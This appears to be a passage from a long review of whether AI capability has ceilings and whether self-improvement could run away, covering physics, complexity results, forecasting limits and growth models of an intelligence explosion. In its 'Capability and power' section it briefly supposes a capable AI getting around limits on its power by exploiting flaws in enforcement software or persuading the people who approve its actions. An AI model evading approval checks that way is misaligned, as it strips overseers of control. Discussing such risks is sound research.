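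None of these margins proves that a machine would be more able than a person. A faster computer takes more steps, but the steps may be useless. For example, a chess program could examine every possible sequence of moves. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and 35^4 is about 1.5 million, so a millionfold increase in speed would let the program look not quite four moves further ahead, counting each side's move separately. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. The big gains came from better ways of choosing what to search.

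The speed comparison is also misleading because a clock tick and a firing neuron do different amounts of work. The brain's roughly 100 billion neurons operate at the same time, and chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Counting bit erasures is a poor measure of ability too. Carlsmith's example is factoring the product of two primes. In theory this needn't erase any bits, because each product has only one pair of prime factors, but it can take an enormous amount of arithmetic.

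The hardware comparison, like Chalmers' argument about the brain, is a much weaker argument against a practical ceiling than against a physical one. Carlsmith says creating the software could be extremely, even prohibitively, difficult.

### Why stop at the human level?

Human brains are a compromise between intelligence and the other needs of an animal. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult has to carry the brain around and find enough food to fuel it, which takes about a fifth of the body's energy. A data centre can fill several buildings and draw megawatts from the grid. The best brain that evolution could produce under its restrictions is therefore unlikely to be the best possible mind.

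One objection is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to work with, yet the large brains that evolved separately in whales, elephants and humans seem to have stopped growing at broadly similar numbers of neurons. This may be because nerve signals are slow and take longer to cross a bigger brain, which is much less of a problem for electronics. A stronger objection is that the brain may already do some things about as well as its resources allow. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano expects this of at least some tasks. If so, a machine could still beat people at those tasks, but only by using more resources than a brain has.

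Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, worked with Marcus Hutter to develop a formal scale that gives no special place to human ability. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average of how well a system performs on every task a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it, and with suitable algorithms their scores rise as they get more compute.

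That makes a plateau at the human level look arbitrary, though not impossible. The brute-force methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for each equal gain in score, so funding could run out long before a system reached the top of the scale. The score is also an average that includes many tasks nobody cares about.

Shah and colleagues rely more on examples. The best chess program in 2024 had an Elo rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, a gap that implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program. The exact percentage is doubtful because people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents, but the program is clearly stronger. DeepMind's early Go program learned partly from human games. A later version played only against itself and also surpassed human experts, so it didn't need superhuman examples to copy. Shah and colleagues also looked for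 a principled reason why AI should stop improving at the level of the best humans and found none, though they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal".

The rules of Go settle who has won, an advantage that many kinds of work lack. Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses research on human experts to explain why this matters. People develop expertise in weather forecasting, chess and livestock judging, where they practise similar tasks and can learn how well they did. Experienced stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists may be little better than novices because their work gives them too little useful feedback.

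The feedback would be just as poor for a machine that learned the same jobs in the same way. Human performance in these fields may therefore be close to a practical ceiling that has nothing to do with the limits skulls and birth place on brain size. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that their existence doesn't mean humans are near them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

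### Millions of copies

A further argument holds even if no single AI system ever surpasses the best human. Sotala, following Bostrom, distinguishes quality superintelligence, a mind that thinks better than people; speed superintelligence, a mind that thinks faster; and collective superintelligence, many minds that together outperform any existing group. Speed and collective superintelligence don't require any individual system to have superhuman insight.

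Training a human scientist takes decades. Once a laboratory has an AI system that can do a scientist's work, it can copy the system, including everything the system has learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could probably run about twenty times as many AI researchers within hours by diverting computers from other work.

The copies can also share what they learn more directly than a surgeon can pass on a year's practice to colleagues. If they start with identical internal settings, each can compute how its own experience should change those settings, and the developer can then average the changes and apply the result to every copy.

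AI systems could do a huge amount of labour. Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which amounts to several hundred thousand years of expert work. A million expert-level copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in one year. Shah and colleagues likewise think that ordinary human skills, applied at much greater scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

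But results don't necessarily grow in proportion to labour. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, adding copies can never make the whole project more than ten times faster. Speeding up each copy helps if the sequential part is thinking, but not if it is waiting for cells to grow. Copies also tend to share blind spots, so a million of them may miss the same error in a proof. Human groups benefit from their members' different skills and ideas, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far a group of near-identical AI systems could do the same. Developers could train copies for different specialities, but that would take extra work and make it harder for the copies to share what they learn.

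Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten. The trend may not last, and more capable systems may need much more compute to begin with.

Even so, copying is the hardest of these arguments to answer for someone who believes AI cannot exceed human level. Even if no individual system exceeds that level, people might be unable to supervise many copies of it. The argument does require AI to first reach roughly human level across most kinds of work, so it fails if the ceiling is well below that.

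### Refusing to rely on a ceiling

Together, these arguments make it unwise to leave out a precaution on the assumption that AI can't pass some level, especially the human level. They don't show that AI has no ceiling, and the energy argument depends on one, since the Landauer limit is needed to calculate the headroom.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, listed "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" on his blog The Technium among the assumptions behind superhuman AI that he thought had no supporting evidence. This is a fair objection to predictions of unlimited intelligence, but it does little to weaken the case for caution, which requires only a reasonable chance that AI systems, individually or in large numbers, will surpass human ability by enough to be dangerous.

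Planners can still use measured limits. If careful tests show that a particular model can't carry out a cyberattack, its developer can reasonably rely on that result until someone gives the model better tools or further training. A claim about every future system needs much stronger support. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to determine, even from the known physical and mathematical limits, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

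## The case that AI capability has limits that matter

The best argument that AI capability has limits that matter is based on narrow limits on what programs can compute, how far ahead anyone can predict, and how quickly anyone can learn from the physical world. Even a limit on a single task can affect people's plans. For example, a bank that encrypts its customers' records depends on no human or machine being able to work out the key in a reasonable time.

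### Questions no program can always answer

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program called Judge could do this. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Judge on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Judge predicts that Contrary will stop and stops if Judge predicts that it will run forever. Judge is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so Judge cannot exist.

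Similar reasoning applies to nearly every question about what programs will eventually do. For example, no method can tell for every possible AI system whether it will ever delete a certain file. An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same limit, because no general method can prove that an arbitrary successor will behave well. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve the halting problem either, but engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs by writing those programs in a form that is easy to check. AI systems could build their successors the same way.

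Chen and colleagues describe a formal result that seems to limit recursive self-improvement more directly: a system cannot leave its computational class by modifying itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), which they cite under an earlier title, defines a class as all the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve with a given set of resources. The result holds because one fixed program could simulate the whole process, including the rewrites, and then give the final version's answer. For example, no ordinary program can solve the halting problem, however many times it rewrites itself.

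Lu assumes that a computer could carry out every revision, that each finished program always gives an answer, and that the system gains no new outside source of answers. He also puts no limit on running time or memory, which makes the result a much weaker limit on AI capability. With unlimited time, an ordinary program can play perfect chess by examining every possible game, so the result puts perfect chess in the same class as noughts and crosses.

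Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they take it to rule out a qualitative jump that stories of self-improvement "casually assume". A system could go from far below human ability to far above it at every computable task without leaving its class, and an intelligence explosion doesn't require solving the halting problem. Lu himself says the theory doesn't limit how far or how fast systems can improve in practice.

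Lu also has a result about testing that may matter more in practice. Suppose a system is learning a hidden rule that depends on the last three binary digits of a number, and it asks a teacher about the numbers 3, 5 and 6. For the kind of rule Lu considers, the answer for 6 follows from the other two, so two different rules can pass all three tests but disagree about the number 1. A system that knows what form the rule takes can ask about 1, 2 and 4 instead and identify the rule with certainty. Lu proves that no general procedure can find such a decisive set of tests for arbitrary programs. A self-improving system may therefore be right but have no way to prove it, which limits how sure anyone can be of the system more than it limits what the system can do.

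### Problems that take too long

3-SAT is the computer science problem of deciding whether a group of on/off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but 100 switches have 2^100 possible settings, about 10^30. A computer that tried a billion billion settings every second would need 40,000 years to try them all, and each extra switch would double the time.

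3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no quick method exists for 3-SAT.

Researchers also relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that any method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n switches, where c is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, so the number multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Anthropic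 released its own proof soon afterwards.

So a limit that experts had used for 27 years to derive other limits was wrong, but the practical limit hardly changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and conditions), far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems. The best exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take about 2^n steps.

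Hard problems rarely prevent good approximate answers, though. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, only a short one. But approximation has limits too. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best achievable number. Earlier work had shown that, if the unique games conjecture was true, no fast method could guarantee more unless P equals NP. OpenAI firmed up this limit in October 2026 by releasing a proof of the conjecture, one of the results Fortnow lists in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The limit is high, however, and applies only to the worst possible guest lists.

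Fortnow goes further in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), saying that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P to equal NP, except for breaking codes. A limit on AI's ability to break codes would matter a great deal to planners, because encryption would protect people even from a vastly more intelligent attacker. But even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that any particular code is safe. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies have unreleased results in this area, though he is much less sure what they are. Even if a code is safe, an attacker might steal the key or trick an employee into revealing it.

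Experts also disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow discusses Anthropic's proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries. He calls this result a major step but thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach "for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away.

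### A proved floor: multiplying matrices

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries of the result, which reduced the count to about n^2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how far such savings can go. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, define it as the infimum of all powers p for which some method needs at most a constant times n^p arithmetic operations to multiply two n × n matrices. Methods can get arbitrarily close to ω, but not below it. ω is at least 2, because the answer has n^2 entries and a computer has to produce them all.

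Decades of human work had lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to about 2.371. According to Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in that value, but he thought there was no strong argument for it.

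| | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before September 2026 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| Proved optimum | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many expected | 2 | 4 times |

AI therefore beat the best human method and also proved that about two thirds of the hoped-for improvement in the exponent, from 2.371 to 2, was impossible. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument for the lower bound. If a faster method existed, somebody could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

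Outside researchers had already re-proved the October upper bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit construction for it, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that OpenAI's approach could not go below 9/4. That barrier applied only to OpenAI's approach, so until November somebody might still have found a different one that did better. People are often in this position when progress stalls. The new result explains why earlier methods couldn't reach 2, but not, as Maier suggests, why they stalled near 2.37, because an improvement from 2.37 to 2.25 was possible all along and people had not found it.

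The lower bound is also far below the number of operations computers use now. Maier reports that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the minimum is 500 million, while the schoolbook method takes a trillion. The theorem would allow a 2,000-fold reduction at that size, though nobody has a practical method that comes close, and Maier doesn't expect the result to change practical computing. The theorem also covers only exact multiplication. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors, and their designers can look for architectures that need fewer or smaller multiplications, so a lower bound on this one operation is a poor guide to how little computation AI could need.

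### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. The error has to double five times to get there, so the forecast is useful for ten days. In general it lasts for

t = T × log2(E/e)

where T is the doubling time, E is the largest tolerable error and e is the error at the start.

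If the forecaster halves the starting error to 0.05 degrees, the forecast lasts twelve days, and each further halving adds two more days. A useful twenty-day forecast would need measurements 32 times as accurate as the original ones, and a thirty-day forecast would need them to be 1,024 times as accurate. Intelligence can improve the forecaster's model of the weather, but once the model is perfect, only better measurements can extend the forecast.

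The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the one before. If the first halving of measurement error added two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, no number of halvings would add more than four days in total.

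This limit on prediction matters for scenarios in which a superintelligent system plans years ahead and foresees every human response. If politics and markets magnify small differences as weather does, such a plan would soon go wrong, however intelligent the system. Nobody has measured how quickly small differences double in politics, so the comparison with weather is only suggestive.

But long forecasts are often unnecessary. A pilot flying from London to New York can't predict every gust, but can correct the aircraft's course as each one arrives. An AI system that revised its plan every hour could likewise pursue a distant goal with short forecasts. It could also rely on averages, which are often predictable when individual events aren't. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In a contest, forecasting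 even two days further ahead than an opponent might be enough to win.

### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar idea to human affairs in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where fast calculation is a great advantage, but think few real-world tasks are like that. Many have a high "irreducible error", which even the best forecaster can't eliminate because the outcome depends partly on chance. They believe people are already close to this limit in some areas.

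They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They also predict that AI will not be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They specify this because subjects in persuasion experiments often have nothing to lose by agreeing, which makes them much easier to persuade than somebody who is being asked to give up their savings.

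In forecasting, for example, even a large error may leave little room for improvement. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance, somebody who always says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and somebody who says 60% will score 0.22. No forecast can average better than 0.21, so the second forecaster can improve by only 0.01.

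Nobody can observe the irreducible error in forecasts directly. A candidate may seem to have a 70% chance of winning to somebody who has read the polls, and a 95% chance to somebody who has also read every local newspaper and can interpret them. The best human forecasters may therefore fall well short of the limit on accuracy. Even a small advantage in accuracy could be valuable to an investor who makes thousands of bets.

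Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has a different weakness. It covers how persuasive AI can be in each conversation, but not how many conversations it can have. An AI system no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster could still do far more harm, because it could talk to millions of people at once and keep going for months. Researchers have begun to test both predictions.

### Slow experiments and scarce data

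Some knowledge takes time to get, however clever the investigator is. Suppose a new drug harms one patient in 10,000. A trial would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and if the harm appears only after five years, the trial would have to last at least that long. An AI system might have good reason to suspect the harm from the drug's chemistry, but somebody would still have to confirm it.

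Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to calculate how much intelligence helps in this situation. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an investigator who picks one hypothesis at a time to test. Intelligence, b, is the probability that the investigator identifies the best hypothesis. Otherwise the choice is random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are worth testing. The chance of a useful test is therefore

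b + (1 − b) × r

If every hypothesis is worth testing, intelligence makes no difference. If almost none are, a perfect investigator (b = 1) progresses at most ten times as fast as one with b = 0.1. If a tenth are, the advantage is 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times.

The time each test takes sets a separate limit. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect investigator needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and only 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as on a computer. An investigator can therefore have a large advantage over others and still make slow progress.

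The tenfold cap follows from the numbers Luuk chose. If the weaker investigator had recognised the best hypothesis only once in a thousand attempts, the cap would have been a thousandfold, and we can't learn from the model which figure fits a comparison between people and a future AI system. The model also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test. But a better scientist might design a quicker experiment, learn more from each result or run many experiments at once.

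A good simulation can replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes or hours, whereas laboratory work on a single protein could take years. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over several decades, and few fields have a collection like that. Luuk also accepts that his argument is weaker for purely digital work. Slow laboratories would delay new medicines much more than new software, including AI software, although AI research has its own bottlenecks.

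### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that people should worry less about an AI system's capability than about its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. By the same reasoning, an extremely capable AI system could have very little power if it had no money, no control of machinery and no authority to act.

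Luuk's simulations give this some support. He added authorisation steps to 10 of the 100 hypotheses an investigator had to work through. In the digital setting, this cut a highly intelligent investigator's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8. Both had to wait for approval, but the wait took up a much larger share of the faster investigator's time. Luuk assumed that nobody could bypass the approvals.

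A capable system might well get around limits on its power, for example by finding a flaw in the software that enforces them or by persuading the person whose approval it needs. People may also give AI systems power without being tricked. A company that lets its AI system spend money and sign contracts without waiting for a manager could outcompete one that doesn't, which would put pressure on its rivals to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor treat limits on AI's power as something people have to build and maintain, so these limits, unlike those on computation or weather forecasting, can disappear if people stop enforcing them.

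## The case that self-improvement could run away

If AI systems took over AI research, each improvement could speed up the search for the next. Whether the process would run away depends on how much each improvement helps. I. J. Good, who gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, hardly discussed this.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument takes only a few lines and has five steps:

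1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. Those machines could design better machines still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 needs some support, because a machine might design better machines than people do and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. This requires the machine to be a better designer than all the people who built it combined. Good compared it only with individuals, but thousands of people build a modern AI system. Running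 many copies of the machine would probably make up the difference.

Step 5 needs much more support than Good gave it when he said an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if every machine can design a better one, the next improvement needn't be as large as the last. In Chalmers' example of shrinking gains, step 4 is true in every generation, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion follows only if the gains don't shrink too quickly.

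In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines, an idea described in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). Machines below that level can build only simpler machines, while each machine above it can build a more complex one, a process he thought could become "explosive". But he never defined complexity precisely, and his threshold, like Good's argument, doesn't rule out that complexity could rise by less and less in each generation.

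### Attempts to fill the gap

One solution is to make the machines faster instead of more intelligent. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineers' work. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast and need only one year for the second. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The total is

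2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so speed would pass every finite level before the end of the fourth year. The gains can't shrink, because every step is a doubling. Instead, the example assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, and that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time. By the twentieth doubling, the AI systems would have about two minutes to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

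Ord credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was more complicated. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists, c, that grows as people buy AI systems to join it. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for the rate of spending on AI, and set both c and x to 1 at the start. His two equations, with a for his constant, are

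dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheap, and in the second, the cost of computing falls faster when the community is large. Solomonoff set the parameter *a* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

For any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this would take about 4.6 years if a year's spending, at the starting price, bought as much computing capacity as the whole human community had. At a hundredth of that spending, it would take 21.5 years, less than five times as long.

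He didn't expect an infinite number of computer scientists, because he wrote that such infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He compared the effect on society to receiving a century's inventions, from aeroplanes to lasers, in a single year. His weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Earlier price falls had required a series of radically new technologies, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

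Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a system that gets better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is different from getting better at a task. A Go program that plays against itself gets better at Go, but its training method stays the same. A seed AI would also find better training methods, which would help it find still better ones.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking how much more intelligence a system would gain by putting its extra intelligence back into research on intelligence. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each unit of improvement leads to another 0.9 units, an initial gain of one unit levels off at a total of ten. If it leads to 1.1 units, the total grows without limit. A fairly small difference in returns can therefore determine whether self-improvement produces a modest boost or runs away.

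Some of his evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew severalfold over a few million years, and he saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns. This is weak evidence about how quickly AI researchers run out of ideas, because natural selection doesn't use brains to design brains.

Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, but points out that it needn't be true of every possible system, or forever, for the argument to work. For example, if superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations are enough, so the conclusion would still hold if the thesis failed at the fiftieth.

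He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires some ability, perhaps programming, whose growth leads to further growth, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science or creating weapons. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve calculation but add very little wisdom.

Chalmers allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention (for example, an effective ban on self-improving AI). His conclusion therefore applies only if nothing stops AI systems from using their abilities. He makes Good's assumption much more precise, but he has little evidence that it is true.

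In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom replaced the assumption with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second, so if effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, the rate falls to two thirds of what it was. Bostrom called the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort the "crossover". From then on, effort grows with the system's ability, and improvement gets faster unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly. The ratio is a good way to organise the question, but it doesn't predict how recalcitrance will change.

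### The modern growth model

Economists already had a way to estimate something like recalcitrance. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that Ord and others now apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, in this case the algorithmic efficiency of AI, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are.
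- λ (lambda) is how well their efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or get in one another's way.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same researchers raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage falls as A rises.

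With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, progress is slower than exponential. In Jones's model, a growing population makes up for this by supplying more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is

L = C × A

where C is the compute available to run them. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

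dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β or, equivalently, since β is positive, when λ/β is above 1.

The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI labour, which eventually produces a further gain of λ/β percent. If λ/β is greater than 1, each gain leads to a larger one, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

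The letter r often causes confusion because it stands for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for the returns to research, λ/β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and theirs is 1.6. The two values always pass 1 together.

The growth exponent also determines how the pace changes. When A doubles, dA/dt rises by a factor of 2^p, but the next doubling has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, takes the following number of months:

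| Growth exponent | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 |
| p = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| p = 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 81 |

Even with p at 0.8, where growth doesn't run away, AI becomes 32 times more efficient in under seven years. With p at 1.5, A reaches infinity after 41 months, only seven months after the 32-fold gain. The simple series credited to Solomonoff has p = 2, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The model gives this value if λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that labour adds up perfectly and ideas never get harder to find.

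Ord argues that a curve that rises to infinity could still describe the early part of an intelligence explosion well, and that this part could cover a very wide range of capability in a short time. Nothing real will reach infinity, and he doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. One obstacle is that the generation time, the time each round of self-improvement takes, is unlikely to shrink to zero.

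The equation also describes the amount of AI labour more directly than the intelligence of AI systems. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because A measures how cheaply AI systems can work. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that would help more. This is reasonable unless capability has a ceiling close to the starting point.

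### Software without new chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems that automate all of AI development could set off a runaway feedback loop without any additional chips. The acceleration would then have to come entirely from software, which here includes training data and the tools around a model as well as its algorithms.

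A software explosion matters mainly because it could happen quickly. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can run an improved AI system on its existing computers almost at once. A software explosion would also be much harder for outsiders to notice, because a company could improve its algorithms in secret, while chip factories and data centres are large and visible.

Automation could speed up research through a jump in labour when AI systems first become able to replace researchers, and through the feedback loop that determines what happens afterwards. Only the feedback loop requires high returns. If labour rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would go about 32 times faster, even if progress then gradually slowed down. A developer could therefore see a dramatic speedup even if λ/β is below 1.

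The 32-fold figure assumes that the extra researchers have everything else they need. The basic equation leaves out the compute that AI researchers also need to run experiments. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same computers for their experiments, many would spend their time waiting.

### The September 2026 white paper

On 28 September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors published a white paper arguing that governments should prepare for a software-driven intelligence explosion. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder; and Eric Horvitz, who set up the 2009 panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the white paper isn't independent support for their earlier argument.

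Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level. They start from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, that OpenAI could generate in a day. They put this at about 10^13. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as a researcher's working day:

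10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, allowing for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power as today's systems. OpenAI would also have to stop using the computers to serve customers. If expert-level AI needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's work, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000, which is still far more than any AI company employs.

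Their main scenario begins when AI systems have automated all AI research. They take λ to be 1.40 and β to be 1.01, which are averages of uncertain estimates from three areas of AI research. The growth exponent is then 1.39, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. After 17 months and about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as it is now.

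The pace reaches tenfold only at the end of this scenario, so the total gain is less extreme than it first sounds. Eight and a half doublings would take 38 months at today's pace, so the scenario fits just over three years of progress into about a year and a half. The gains would be more dramatic if progress stayed at the tenfold pace or kept accelerating. But with the same numbers, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months, only two months after the pace reaches tenfold, so the model is least reliable in the period when it predicts the most alarming gains.

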